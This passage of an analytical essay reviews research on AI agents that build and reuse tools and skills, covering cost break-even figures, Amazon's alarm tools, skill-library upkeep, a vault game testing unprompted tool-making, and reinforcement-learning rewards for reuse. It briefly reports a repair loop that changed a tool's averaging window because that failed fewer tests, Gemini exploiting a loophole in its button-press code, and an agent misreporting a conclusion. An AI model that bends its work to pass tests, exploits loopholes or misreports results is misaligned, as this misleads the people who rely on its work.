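Compiling all 87 tasks with Sonnet cost $67, including failed attempts and repairs. Reusing each procedure once saved $64, so breaking even takes 1.05 rounds of reuse, which Ni and colleagues report as 1.1. The user is $3 behind after one round and $61 ahead after two. With Opus, compiling cost $116 and each round saved $79, so breaking even takes 1.5 rounds. The user is $37 behind after one round and $42 ahead after two.

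These totals make the typical task look better than it was, because a few long tasks account for much of the saving. The median task needed 1.3 reuses to break even with Sonnet and 2.2 with Opus. Because reuses come in whole numbers, about half the tasks needed three or more with Opus.

Compiling a task saves tokens sooner than it saves money, because tokens vary in price. Compiling a task and then reusing the procedure once took 45% fewer tokens than the first run with Sonnet and 16% fewer with Opus. About 95% of the tokens in a first run were text that the model had recently read, which Anthropic bills at a tenth of the normal input price. A compiler writes a lot of new code, and output costs five times as much as input. On these figures, a token used for compiling cost roughly twice as much as a token used in an ordinary run.

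The number of rounds needed to recover the cost of compiling depends even more on what the agent would otherwise have done. Ni and colleagues also gave the model the raw record of the first run, which saved 54% of the tokens with Sonnet and 49% with Opus, at similar scores. The record costs nothing to prepare because it already exists. Compiled procedures saved a further $24 per round over the raw record with Sonnet and $29 with Opus. Compared with using the raw record, compiling takes three rounds to recover its $67 cost with Sonnet and five to recover its $116 cost with Opus.

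Even five is a small number for a job that recurs monthly. The raw record may also look better here than in practice, because it contains the full working for the exact request that the agent then repeats.

A cheaper model can also use stored procedures that a more expensive model compiled, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with GPT-4's tools. With procedures compiled by Opus, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its average score from 0.42 to 0.65 and used 80% fewer tokens. As with GPT-4's tools, some of the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on reuse.

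### When the request changes

A stored tool may be reused on new data, such as next month's spreadsheets with the same columns but different numbers. To test this kind of reuse, Ni and colleagues took 24 tasks that both models had solved and changed one thing at a time. In 23 versions they changed the data or a stated parameter so that the old answer would be wrong. In 19 they renamed files, and in 24 they reworded the request.

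The savings held up when the data or a parameter changed. The stored procedures used 82% fewer tokens with Sonnet and 72% fewer with Opus than the skill alone, and scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Every procedure came from a successful run, so the savings can't come from repeating failures with fewer tokens. This is much better evidence of useful reuse than the main result, though the changes to the data and parameters were small and the sample leaves out every task that the agents had failed.

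Three of Sonnet's procedures gave wrong answers because the compiler had written a value from the original request into the program instead of leaving it as an input. Replay can't catch this mistake because it runs the program with the original values, for which the fixed value is correct. In the spreadsheet example, a script with "March" written into it would pass every test in March and report March's totals again in April. Replaying each program with a second, altered request might catch such errors, but making the tool would take more work.

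### Amazon's alarm tools

SkillCache compiles a procedure from one run, and reusing it can make up for that effort almost immediately. Amazon put far more work into testing its tools in advance, for a system it knew would run thousands of times. Amazon's agent diagnoses alarms at warehouse docks, for instance when robots stand idle because a conveyor upstream has jammed. It follows a written procedure with 44 checks on live data and needs three to ten of them for each alarm. In the earlier design, a second agent wrote new code for each check, which usually took ten to twenty model calls.

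Kujanpää and colleagues replaced that code with one tool per check. To make a tool, an agent first carries out the check on three past cases using the live data systems. A tool-making model uses the record of this work to see what the data look like, including details the written procedure leaves out, such as field names and missing values. The model then writes a function, and the pipeline tests it on 100 to 200 past cases with known answers. If the function gets any wrong, a model diagnoses the failures and the tool-maker tries again, for up to three rounds.

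Making the whole library took about 800,000 tokens. In production the tools cut the agent's output from 14,998 tokens per alarm to 6,225, a saving of 8,773. At that rate, the library saves more tokens than it took to make after 92 alarms. Amazon has since used it on more than 5,000 alarms, which at the same average saving comes to about 44 million tokens saved, or 55 times the number used to make the tools.

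This calculation is rough, because the model that made the tools is larger than the one that uses them, so its tokens probably cost more. It also omits the cost of the experts who specified the correct answers and the people who review each tool. These costs would have to be very large to overturn a margin of 55 to one, but they could easily exceed the cost of the tokens.

Amazon cared more about speed and errors than about tokens. The tools return such short answers that the main agent can call them without the second agent. In a test using the same model throughout, this cut the median response time by 62%, on top of the 42% the tools had already saved. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The agent that wrote its own code had sometimes queried a similar but wrong measure, or reached the right conclusion and then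 misreported it.

Kujanpää and colleagues also tested which parts of the pipeline were worth their cost. They counted a tool as successful only if it answered every case in a separate test set correctly.

| What the tool-maker had | Successful tools |
|---|---|
| Written procedure only | 75.7% |
| Procedure and record of real runs | 84.9% |
| Procedure and repair after testing | 89.3% |
| All three | 94.5% |

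As at NVIDIA, a record of real work led to better tools, but it mattered less for a stronger tool-maker. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 94.3% with ten rounds of repair and no record. Adding the record raised this only to 94.5% but cut the tokens used to produce the tools by 29%.

Most of the remaining failures came from the instructions and the test cases. In one check, the procedure didn't specify clearly which five minutes of data to average. The first draft of the tool was nearly right, but the repair loop replaced its five-minute average with a ten-minute one because that failed fewer tests. Adding test cases and clarifying the instructions raised the success rate to 99.9% in a trial with Opus.

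### Recurring steps in the logs

Amazon's engineers could find the repeated steps in a written procedure. Without one, a company can look for repetition in records of past runs. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this. A meta-tool combines several existing tool calls into one. If an office agent keeps looking up an employee and then fetching one of that person's documents, a single tool can do both, and the agent skips the model call in between.

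The method first combines all the recorded runs into one branching diagram of steps. Experts then write rules about which steps are equivalent. For example, reading two files in either order leads to the same state, so those branches can merge. An algorithm finds the most common pair of consecutive steps and keeps adding the next step as long as more than half of the runs that reached the last step continued to it. It ignores any sequence that appears in fewer than a minimum number of runs.

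The savings were modest. On VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on imitation websites, model calls fell by 5.6% with GPT-5.1 and 10.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AppWorld, which has 168 tasks in imitation phone apps, they fell by between 7.2% and 11.9%. Agents used a meta-tool on 98.2% of the AppWorld tasks, but all five AppWorld meta-tools were for logging in to an app. On VisualWebArena, where the tasks diverge sooner, GPT-5.1 used meta-tools on 30.6% of tasks and Claude on 16.3%. Abuzakuk and colleagues found the sequences in runs of the same benchmarks on which they measured the savings, which favours the tools.

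Their cost figures cover running the agents but not the experts' time. With GPT-5.1, the meta-tools saved $4.74 over the whole of AppWorld, or just under three cents per task. If an expert paid $100 an hour took one hour to write the rules and the five tools, it would take about 3,500 tasks to recover that cost. A large company might run that many in a day, but a small one might never reach that number. When people help make a tool, their wages can affect the break-even count much more than token costs do.

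### Deciding before the second request

The three systems also differ in who decides that a tool is worth making. SkillCache's harness compiles a procedure after every first run, and the model chooses only whether to use it later. At Amazon, engineers decided that every check would get a tool, and people approve each one before it goes into service. For the meta-tools, experts set the rules and the minimum number of runs, and the algorithm does the rest. No model in these systems weighs the cost of making a tool against how often it expects to use it. The savings are evidence that making tools can be worthwhile, but the people who built the systems made that judgment.

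Those people also had better information than an agent usually has. Amazon knew roughly how many alarms to expect, and anyone mining logs can count past repeats. SkillCache compiles a procedure before anyone can tell whether the request will recur. In NVIDIA's test every request recurred, so no procedure went unused.

If only one request in ten came back, the harness would make ten procedures for each one it used. Each recurring request would then have to come back 11 times with Sonnet, or 15 with Opus, to cover the cost of all ten. The harness could avoid most of this waste by keeping the record, which is nearly free, and compiling only when a second request of the same kind arrives, but the second user would have to wait while the compiler worked. Cai and colleagues' dispatcher similarly waited for repeats.

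With Opus, reusing a compiled tool once saved enough tokens to offset those used to compile it for only 39 of the 87 tasks. An agent that could predict which tasks those were, or which requests would recur many times, could save even more tokens by skipping much of the compiling that uses more than it saves.

### Finding and reading the right skill

A stored tool saves nothing unless the agent finds it. Ni and colleagues gave each task its own procedure, so their break-even counts don't include searching a library or choosing the wrong procedure. The SkillsBench tests with distractors suggest that these could matter a great deal in a large library.

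Shortening a skill reduces the tokens needed to read it, but can increase the tokens an agent uses on the task. In *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026), Xing, Chen and colleagues rewrote SkillsBench's skills without changing the tasks or tests. One style of rewriting shortened the documents but kept the ordered steps and checks, and agents then used 1.14 times as many tokens on the work itself. This is probably because a skill's value often lies in a few small details, such as a command-line option or an exact threshold, which an agent must rediscover by trial and error if they are removed.

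No single style of rewriting worked best for every task, so Xing and colleagues trained a simple model to choose one for each. On 20 new tasks, this cut total token cost by 7.0% without lowering quality. They trained the model on results from 66 other tasks. Even if collecting those results took only one extra run per task, at the usual token cost, it would take about 940 later runs at a 7% saving to recover the cost of those extra runs.

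### Upkeep and decay

Software that nobody maintains gets harder to use as duplicates, outdated parts and missing checks build up. Programmers call this technical debt, and Song, Pu and Zhao (2026) apply the idea to skill libraries in *SkillOps*. They started with 229 real skills and enlarged the library to as many as 2,000 by adding damaged copies, such as ones with an outdated method or the wrong kind of input. The share of damaged skills rose from 15% to 90% as the library grew. Several kinds of agent then used the libraries to plan household tasks in a text-based simulation.

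| How the agent chooses skills | Success, 200 skills | Success, 2,000 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Search by keyword and meaning | 43.4% | 35.9% |
| Search along links between skills | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| A model ranks the skills | 51.0% | 49.4% |
| Agent repairs skills as it works | 41.6% | 40.9% |
| SkillOps | 79.5% | 80.5% |

Agents that relied on search alone lost 7.5 points, while the others lost about two points or less. These losses are small for a library that is nine-tenths damaged, but the test probably understates the harm because it only checks whether a plan's steps exactly match a reference sequence. A damaged skill can mislead the agent's planning but can't crash halfway through a job. The damage was also artificial, and real skills may go wrong in different ways.

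SkillOps's large lead in this test isn't a fair measure of what maintenance is worth, because the other agents lacked the correct details of each task, which they had received in an earlier comparison. The agent that uses a model to rank skills scored 70.6% with those details and 51.0% without them, while SkillOps scored 79.5% both times.

A better test is to clean the library and give it to other agents. SkillOps does this with fixed rules that merge duplicates, remove little-used skills and add missing checks. On a library of 200 skills, cleaning raised the success rates of seven other agents by 0 to 2.9 points. Song and colleagues tested 185 tasks with three samples of the library, so the smaller gains could be chance. Cleaning 2,000 skills takes under a second and needs almost no model calls, so even a small gain is worth having. However, simple rules will miss skills that do the same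 job but are worded differently.

Amazon's tools are one example of upkeep in live use, where the problems came from the data around the tools. One field had a different type in the live system than in the test data. One source counted all events to date, but the procedure referred only to current ones. Another switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. The first problem caused an error message, but in the other two cases the tools kept running without one. A monitoring agent caught those two because the pattern of results looked wrong.

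An agent that writes fresh code for every request can adapt to some of these changes, and Amazon's earlier agent had silently worked around the mismatched field. A stored tool can't do that, but its consistency made the problems visible. Repairing one takes few tokens. The 44 tools took 800,000 tokens to make, which is about 18,000 each, or roughly what the library saves on two alarms. The larger burden is probably the time people spend reviewing each new version, which the token total doesn't include.

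## Whether agents build tools when nobody asks them to

Most research on tool-writing agents measures how well an agent makes tools after someone has suggested making them. At NVIDIA and Amazon, people decided which tools were worth making, and in Voyager and SkillCraft the idea came from the harness or the prompt. Testing whether an agent would make a tool without the suggestion requires a task it can finish without one and a prompt that doesn't mention making one.

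*LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a similar game, named after the site of the first documented human tool use.

### A vault with two ways out

The agent starts in a sealed vault with nine, ten or eleven locked doors and must open them all. Examining an object, combining two held objects, and using an object on a door each take one action, while picking things up takes none. When the agent examines a door, a key and a part fall out. The key fits a random door, so the agent often finds keys it already has. The part is one of two, three or four types, depending on the setting. One pair of types combines into a machine, and using the machine on any door produces that door's key.

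The instructions list the actions, including combining, but don't mention a machine. The agent can win without one by searching until it has every key.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues named every object with a random letter to keep models from guessing the recipe from their training data, as GPT-4 could in Minecraft. In a trial of different kinds of names, Claude Opus won 26 episodes with single letters and 24 of 40 with invented words such as "mifkand", though the invented words led it to make up rules for a fantasy game. With random strings of letters and digits, it lost track of its objects and won no episodes.

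With ten doors and four part types, the first search always produces a new key. Once the agent has nine keys, each search has only a one in ten chance of producing the last one, which therefore takes ten searches on average. Adding up the expected searches for all ten keys gives

10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/1 ≈ 29.3.

Using the keys takes ten more actions, so the agent can expect to need about 39 in total.

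For the machine, by a similar sum, finding all four part types takes about 8.3 searches. Four types make six pairs, and the agent tries 3.5 on average to find the right one. After that it needs at most two actions per door, one to produce the key and one to use it. The total is 8.3 + 3.5 + 20, or about 32 actions.

The true figure is lower, because the agent also collects keys while looking for parts. After eight searches it typically has about six of the ten keys. Finding the other four takes about 21 more searches without the machine, or about 7.5 actions with it, including the trial combinations. Counting the keys found along the way, the whole game takes about 26 actions with the machine.

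Building is also safer, because the agent fails if it exceeds its action budget. The budget is 1.2 times the expected number of actions for searching, or 47 actions with ten doors. An agent that only searches succeeds within that budget about 81% of the time. An agent that builds has enough actions to find all four part types and try all six pairs in about 99% of games.

### Dividing success into parts

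Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues separate the ways an agent can succeed or fail with the equation

S = C × R × E + G.

- S, success, is the probability that the agent opens every door within the budget.
- C, curiosity, is the probability that it ever holds both parts the machine needs.
- R, recognition, is the probability that it builds the machine if it holds them.
- E, efficiency, is the probability that it wins if it has built the machine.
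- G, for "grind", is the probability that it wins without building the machine.

An agent can't build the machine without the parts, so C × R × E is the probability that it has the parts, builds the machine and wins. G is the probability of all other wins. The equation is always true and predicts nothing by itself, but it shows why you can't tell from a success rate whether an agent makes tools. Suppose one model has C = 0.8, R = 0.6, E = 0.7 and G = 0.2, and another has C = 0.95, R = 0.2, E = 0.9 and G = 0.6. The second model wins more of its games (77% compared with 54%) but builds the machine less than half as often.

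### Larger models often built less

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and seven open-weight Qwen models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model played 180 episodes, 20 in each of nine settings.

Larger models generally won more often, but Opus built the machine less often than Haiku, and the 27-billion-parameter (27B) version of Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4B version. The difference was in R, because the larger models more often held the right pair without ever combining it. They generally did better at getting the parts and at winning once they had the machine.

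In a harder version of the game, the agent has to combine parts into larger parts before it can build the machine. Sonnet and Opus were much less likely than Haiku to make the first combination. Once they had made one, larger models were about as likely as smaller ones to build the machine. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that the model was already inclined to build in the episodes that reached this stage. Another possibility is that the larger models avoided using an action on a combination that might do nothing, until the first success showed that combining parts could work.

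The trend with model size is not entirely regular. Four of the Qwen models built tools so rarely that the researchers left them out of their main charts. These included the smallest, Qwen3.5 2B, and the largest, Qwen2.5 72B. The three Claude models come from different releases, and Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, so Opus and Haiku may differ in many ways besides size.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

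The second experiment removes the search for parts. An agent has to do a long division with a dividend of 8 to 16 digits, and can call between 4 and 20 ready-made tools. One returns the answer immediately and the rest return "no result". All have the same description, which explains only that calling the tool may or may not help. The agent can also end the episode by working out the answer itself and submitting it.

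Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues used only Qwen models in this experiment, and ran each through 180 episodes in which every tool returned "no result". They then scored each episode several times, each time treating a different tool as the working one and counting it as found if the model had called it. Recognition here is therefore the share of available tools that a model tried. Episodes offered between eight and nine tools on average, and the 27B model averaged 0.2 calls, or about 2% of the tools, which matches its reported score of 0.02.

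| Qwen3.5 model | Tool calls per episode | Found the working tool | Found it when told that one tool worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Success rose from 0.46 with the smallest model to 0.88 with the largest, while use of the working tool almost disappeared. The 2B model solved only 35 of the 180 problems by hand, so it needed the tools. The 27B model solved 157 by hand and called no tools in 154 episodes.

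In another version, the researchers added to the prompt that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which. The 27B model then made 5.6 calls per episode and found the working tool 60% of the time. It had already been able to search through the tools, but didn't do so without the hint. The middle-sized models improved less, and the 9B model still called no tool in 80 of 180 episodes.

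### Whether the larger models chose badly

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly commit to working by hand and stop exploring. They call this "often shortsighted", because harder problems will eventually require a reusable procedure. They also think middle-sized models are overconfident and attempt work by hand that they can't do reliably.

The long-division results don't show that the 27B model was shortsighted. The working tool takes no inputs and gives the answer to one problem, so finding it would not have helped with any later task. The prompt also told the model to act efficiently under a strict token budget and to call at most one tool per turn. Even if the model had known that one of the nine tools worked, it would have needed five calls on average to find it. In the version without the hint, it had no reason to believe that any of them worked,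 and it could do the division itself.

On the other hand, the budget was loose, allowing 1,800 tokens for every tool on offer. If only accuracy mattered, a model could have tried them all before submitting its own answer. This would have raised the 27B model's score, since it got about one problem in eight wrong without tools.

Overconfidence fits some of the other models better. Qwen3 32B solved none of its 180 problems by hand, yet it found the working tool only 6% of the time, compared with 85% when it was told that one tool worked. Qwen3 32B also got no feedback that its answers were wrong, because the first answer it submitted ended the episode. The researchers had turned off thinking, the reasoning a model can write before it answers, for both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. With thinking on, such a model might have noticed that its arithmetic was unreliable and tried the tools, or become good enough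 at division not to need them.

The vault game is a better test of investment, because the machine saves actions on every door the agent still needs a key for. The agent must also put in effort first, by trying combinations. But the comparison of 39 actions with 32 assumes knowledge that the agent doesn't have. It doesn't know that a machine exists, how many types of part there are or what a combination would do.

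The prompt may also discourage experiments, since its instructions are to think briefly and to open the doors "using as few actions as possible". A model that follows these instructions closely might avoid untested combinations because they could waste actions. If larger models follow instructions more closely, this might explain why they build less, though nobody has tested it by changing the prompt.

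That excuse is weak when there are only two part types. There is one possible pair, and an agent with ten doors can test it using one of its 47 actions. An agent that holds both parts and never tries combining them is probably making a mistake. With four types, most combinations do nothing, so giving up after two or three failures is easier to defend. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues report averages over all nine settings, which don't show how often agents with only two part types left the pair untested. They have released the episode logs, so anyone could check.

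Both experiments measure how willing a model is to try something that might help. This matters for tool-making because an agent can't put effort into a tool it never discovers. But a model could explore an unfamiliar game poorly and still judge well when a script is worth writing.

### A reminder after every command

Agents that fix real software can already write scripts. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with only a command line and writes its own tools while it works on a bug. One tool searches code, skips irrelevant folders and shows at most 20 matches. Another prints library catalogue records in readable form, which helped with a bug in software for cataloguing books.

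Xia and colleagues present this as the agent autonomously improving itself, but their prompt includes a section on creating tools, with an example. They tell the agent that it should "at least create a simple edit tool" and that tools don't have to be general. After each command that succeeds and returns a normal-length result, the harness also prompts the agent to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help, with a note that being able to use basic commands is no reason not to make one.

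The researchers decided that the agent should make tools, but the agent still chooses what else to build. For example, nobody told it to write a reader for catalogue records.

Xia and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 problems. Without the instructions, the agent solved 62%. With the opening instructions alone, it made 2.92 tools per problem and solved 64%. With the reminders as well, it made 3.28 tools per problem and solved 76%. They credit the reminders with prompting tools that suit the particular bug. But six more problems solved is a large gain from only about a third of a tool more per problem, and regularly reviewing its progress might help the agent whether or not it makes a tool. Testing reminders that don't mention tools would separate the two effects.

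The researchers list zero tools for the version without instructions to create them, but they define that version as the one without tool creation. Claude may still have written scripts there, because the agent could create files and its standard instructions recommended a script to reproduce the bug. A count of the general-purpose scripts it wrote would have been direct evidence about unprompted tool-making.

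The full benchmark has 500 problems, and the gains there are smaller:

| Model | Solved without tool instructions | Solved with them | Cost per problem without | Cost per problem with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

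The tools raised accuracy for all four models but reduced the cost for only one, by a cent. With Claude, each problem cost about a fifth more. The agent discards its tools after each problem, so it can't recover their cost by reusing them on later ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that future work could save the tools as skills.

The same instructions can make a weak model perform worse. GPT-5 nano solved 44% of the 50 problems without them and 14% with them. It failed to interpret the tools' purpose correctly and often got stuck in a loop. In the vault, the larger models built less than some smaller ones, whereas here the stronger models gained most from building. The two results are compatible because Xia and colleagues told every model to make tools, while Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave no such instruction.

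### Gemini's tools in Pokémon

Google's Gemini models have played several Pokémon games in long public runs. In the first, Pokémon Blue, people supplied the tools, although the models' Pokémon tools are a popular example of an agent inventing what it needs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes two of these tools, one for finding paths and one for solving boulder puzzles. Each was another copy of Gemini with a specialised prompt. People added the boulder tool partway through the game, after Gemini had solved two of four puzzles alone and was making slow progress on the others.

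In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that from Pokémon Yellow Legacy on, they replaced Gemini's specialised helpers with general functions for running code, defining sub-agents, editing notes and creating tools. The researchers say Gemini then built pathfinders, battle advisers and reusable scripts "without being asked to". In one case it found a loophole in how its code could press buttons and used it to build a general tool for entering a whole sequence of presses.

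This is the best evidence here for unprompted tool-making, but it has two weaknesses. Gemini had a function for creating tools, so making them was optional but not strictly unprompted. The paper also doesn't reproduce the instructions for these runs, and Gemini's notes suggest that they were detailed. At one point it wrote that it had completed "the mandatory self-assessment", then went on to an eleventh item about untested assumptions. Elsewhere, it criticised itself for not immediately using a tool it had just defined. These rules might have come from Gemini or from its prompt.

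The second note comes from an episode that looks very much like an attempt to save effort. Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant but kept overshooting in a menu. It deleted an older tool to make room and wrote a new one to move through the list of destinations. To run the tool, it had to enter "tool" in the field for button presses. It entered "Down" instead, so the game moved the cursor down one line. Gemini treated this as the tool's advice and repeated the same call 842 times. After 1,003 turns and about three and a half hours, it had gone through the whole list and found that the Power Plant wasn't on it.

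Karten and colleagues also noticed that Gemini mostly created tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after meeting a new obstacle, and stopped once it had been stuck for more than 500. An agent responding to repetition might instead create more tools the longer it was stuck, because hundreds of repeats are good evidence that more will follow. However, the long history may have made it harder for Gemini to generate new ideas.

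The researchers then automated the process in a system called Continual Harness. At regular intervals, a separate call to the model reads the recent history, turns successful sequences into skills, repairs broken skills, and edits the agent's prompt, notes and sub-agents. With Gemini 3 Pro playing Pokémon Emerald, the agent reached every milestone at a median cost of $130, compared with 98% of milestones for $215 when it had only the basic controls. With the much weaker Flash-Lite, the agent reached 20% of milestones with only the basic controls and 13% or less with every version of Continual Harness.

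The saving with Pro is large, but the harness schedules the skill-writing rather than leaving it to the agent. Most of the skills were never used, and a small group accounted for most of the calls. An agent that wrote a skill only when it expected to need it again should produce fewer unused skills, although it would still produce some because it can't foresee the rest of the game.

### When Claude Code saves a skill

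Most people would meet this behaviour in commercial coding agents. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, recommends creating a skill when "you keep pasting the same instructions" or a procedure into the chat. That advice is for the user, who notices the repetition and decides that a skill is worth having.

Claude Code also has commands that Anthropic designed to save skills. `/run-skill-generator` gets the user's software running from a clean start, then saves the steps that worked as a skill for later sessions. Anthropic recommends running it once per project, and again if the steps change. `/verify` checks a change by running the software. If it has no stored procedure and has to work out how to start the software, it saves the steps that worked.

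Both commands reduce later work, since future runs don't have to rediscover the steps. But they save the procedure regardless of how long the project will last. Until a recent version, Claude could also start `/verify` by itself, but now only the user can.

An earlier change to `/verify` shows how closely the behaviour follows the wording of an instruction. Anthropic used to tell Claude to add anything a run had learned to the saved file, which caused frequent conflicts when several people's copies changed at once. Anthropic now has Claude edit the file only when the file has caused a run to go wrong, for instance because a step was missing. An observer who didn't know about the new instruction might have thought Claude had become more selective because it was getting better at judging what was worth keeping.

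Claude could still write a skill without any of these commands, because Claude Code loads new skill files that appear in the right folder, but the documentation doesn't show how often Claude does this. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a research harness in which the agent can request a new skill itself, or a command called `/refine` can have a model look for useful ones in the background. The harness records what triggered each edit and what the edit was meant to achieve. A researcher could use such records to count the skills that an agent requested itself, and then check whether any instruction had suggested them.

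### Changing the number of doors

Even a reliable count of unprompted tools wouldn't show whether agents build them out of habit or because they expect to save work later. Testing this requires changing the expected number of repeats while keeping the rest of the task the same, which neither Live-SWE-agent nor the Pokémon runs did. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues used nine, ten and eleven doors, which are too close together to reveal much, and chose only settings in which building was the better option.

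Their game could easily provide the test. Each door is a repeat of the same job, and these are the expected actions with four part types, using their formulas:

| Doors | By searching | By building, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 29.7 | 27.8 |
| 10 | 39.3 | 31.8 |
| 20 | 92.0 | 51.8 |

The agent would first need to learn what the machine does, from the instructions or a practice game, so that the test measured its judgment rather than its curiosity. The experimenter would then change only the number of doors. An agent that weighs effort should search with three doors and build with twenty. An agent that builds out of habit would build in both cases, and one that dislikes trying combinations would search in both. To test whether agents also invest in later tasks, the experimenter could keep the vault at three doors and tell some agents that they will face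 nine more vaults with the same recipe, and others that this vault is the last.

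## Whether training gives models a reason to save effort

An agent that searched a vault with three doors but built the machine for one with twenty would be responding to the amount of work ahead. It would still be unclear why the amount mattered to it, since a language model doesn't pay for its tokens and has nothing else to do with the time. If models do try to save effort, the habit probably comes from their training or instructions.

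### Four ways effort could come to matter

Developers do much of this training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring rule, called the reward, grades each attempt. The training then makes behaviour from the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward subtracts points for every token or step, short successes score best and the model tends to produce more of them. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of this kind for a small research model. The companies behind the leading commercial models rarely publish their reward formulas, so outsiders can't tell whether those models were trained with a similar penalty.

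A prompt or setting can also limit effort, as is well documented for current models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared the effort levels that users can set. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. At higher levels, agents checked their work more, and they searched for a solution more often instead of working it out.

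Limited context can give models a third reason to save effort. Every model can read only so much text at once, and training often imposes a tighter limit. If the harness cuts off an attempt that runs too long, the model gets a lower reward for the unfinished task, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include length.

The fourth is imitation. Human programmers put repeated steps into functions, and a model could copy that habit from their code without having their reason for it. Measuring how much of models' tool-writing comes from imitation is hard because it would require comparing a model before and after its later training.

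### SAGE and the bonus for reuse

*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent to build a skill library. The paper appeared at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. SAGE uses AppWorld, which has 750 tasks in simulated phone apps, grouped into scenarios of three. In one scenario, a task is to text the user's parents and siblings who have no account with Venmo, a payment app. The next task is to do the same for siblings and roommates.

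In training, the agent does two tasks in a row from the same scenario. It starts the first with an empty library, writes and runs functions, and saves those that run without an error. It can then call them in the second task.

Let r1 and r2 be the scores on the two tasks, from 0 to 1. Let s1 and s2 equal 1 if the agent fully completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let u equal 1 if the second task uses a skill from the first. The rewards are

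R1 = r1 + s1 × s2 × u

R2 = r2 + s2 × u

with a penalty of one point if the agent ends a task without writing code.

An agent that completes both tasks earns four points if it reuses a skill and two if it doesn't. The reward formula doesn't include tokens or steps, so an agent that used 10,000 tokens to write and reuse a function would score twice as much as one that finished both tasks in 1,000 tokens by calling the apps directly.

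The bonus on the first task encourages the agent to write functions for later use. But every training pair included a second task of the same kind, so an agent that always wrote functions would earn as much as one that judged when they would be useful. The prompt also tells the agent to define functions rather than call the apps directly.

Length can still affect training indirectly. The method compares eight attempts at the same pair of tasks and reinforces those that score above average, dividing each attempt's adjustment by its number of tokens. Each token in a 500-token success is therefore reinforced twice as strongly as one in an equally good 1,000-token success. But each token in a long failure is also discouraged less than one in a short failure, so the overall effect on effort is unclear. The harness also stopped attempts after 40 turns or about 28,000 tokens.

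### Where SAGE's savings came from

The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, was bad at using a library from instructions alone. Wang, Yan and colleagues first trained it on 1,129 successful examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then applied SAGE. These are the results on AppWorld's 168 standard test tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three solved | Steps | Tokens written |
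|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Claude's examples, then reinforcement learning, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

SAGE completed about five more of the 56 scenarios than the system in the first row, a gain of 8.9 percentage points, and used 26% fewer steps and 59% fewer tokens. It also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 57.1% of the tasks. LOOP, an earlier reinforcement-learning method without a library, solved 71.3% of the tasks and 53.6% of the scenarios.

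The second row shows that most of the saving in tokens didn't come from the library. A model trained on the same examples from Claude, but with no library, wrote fewer tokens than SAGE. Training on the examples alone had cut the agent's output from 2,988 tokens to 1,340. Imitation reduced effort here, although the agent imitated another model rather than human programmers.

The last row comes close to the comparison Suppa and Kopčan recommended, between keeping tools and discarding them. With an empty library, the trained agent still writes functions but can't use them on later tasks. Keeping the functions cut both tokens and steps by 24%, even counting the tokens used to write them. The token count excludes what the model reads, which a library increases. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, but the agent completed more scenarios, so the library mainly made it more consistent across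 similar tasks.

Wang, Yan and colleagues also removed the bonus for reuse and rewarded the agent only for completing tasks. The agent used skills less and completed fewer scenarios (55.4%), but it wrote almost exactly as many tokens (1,469), so the bonus increased reuse without reducing tokens. Training on three tasks in a row, which gave each skill more chances to be useful, raised the count to 2,585. The researchers suggest that longer chains of tasks unbalanced the rewards and made training less stable.

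### Training one model to make and use tools

Tam and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both to build tools and to use them, in a system called SMITH. In a building task, the model is given four worked questions from one of 13 categories, such as ciphers or the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It writes a Python function and a short description of how to call it. A copy of the model, which receives the description but not the code, then tries the tool on up to 16 harder questions.

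The building reward is the share of those questions that the copy answers correctly by calling the tool, plus half a point if the description matches the function. A correct answer reached without the tool does not count. A separate language-model judge rates the code and the description from −0.5 to 1, and this score is a distinct reward in training.

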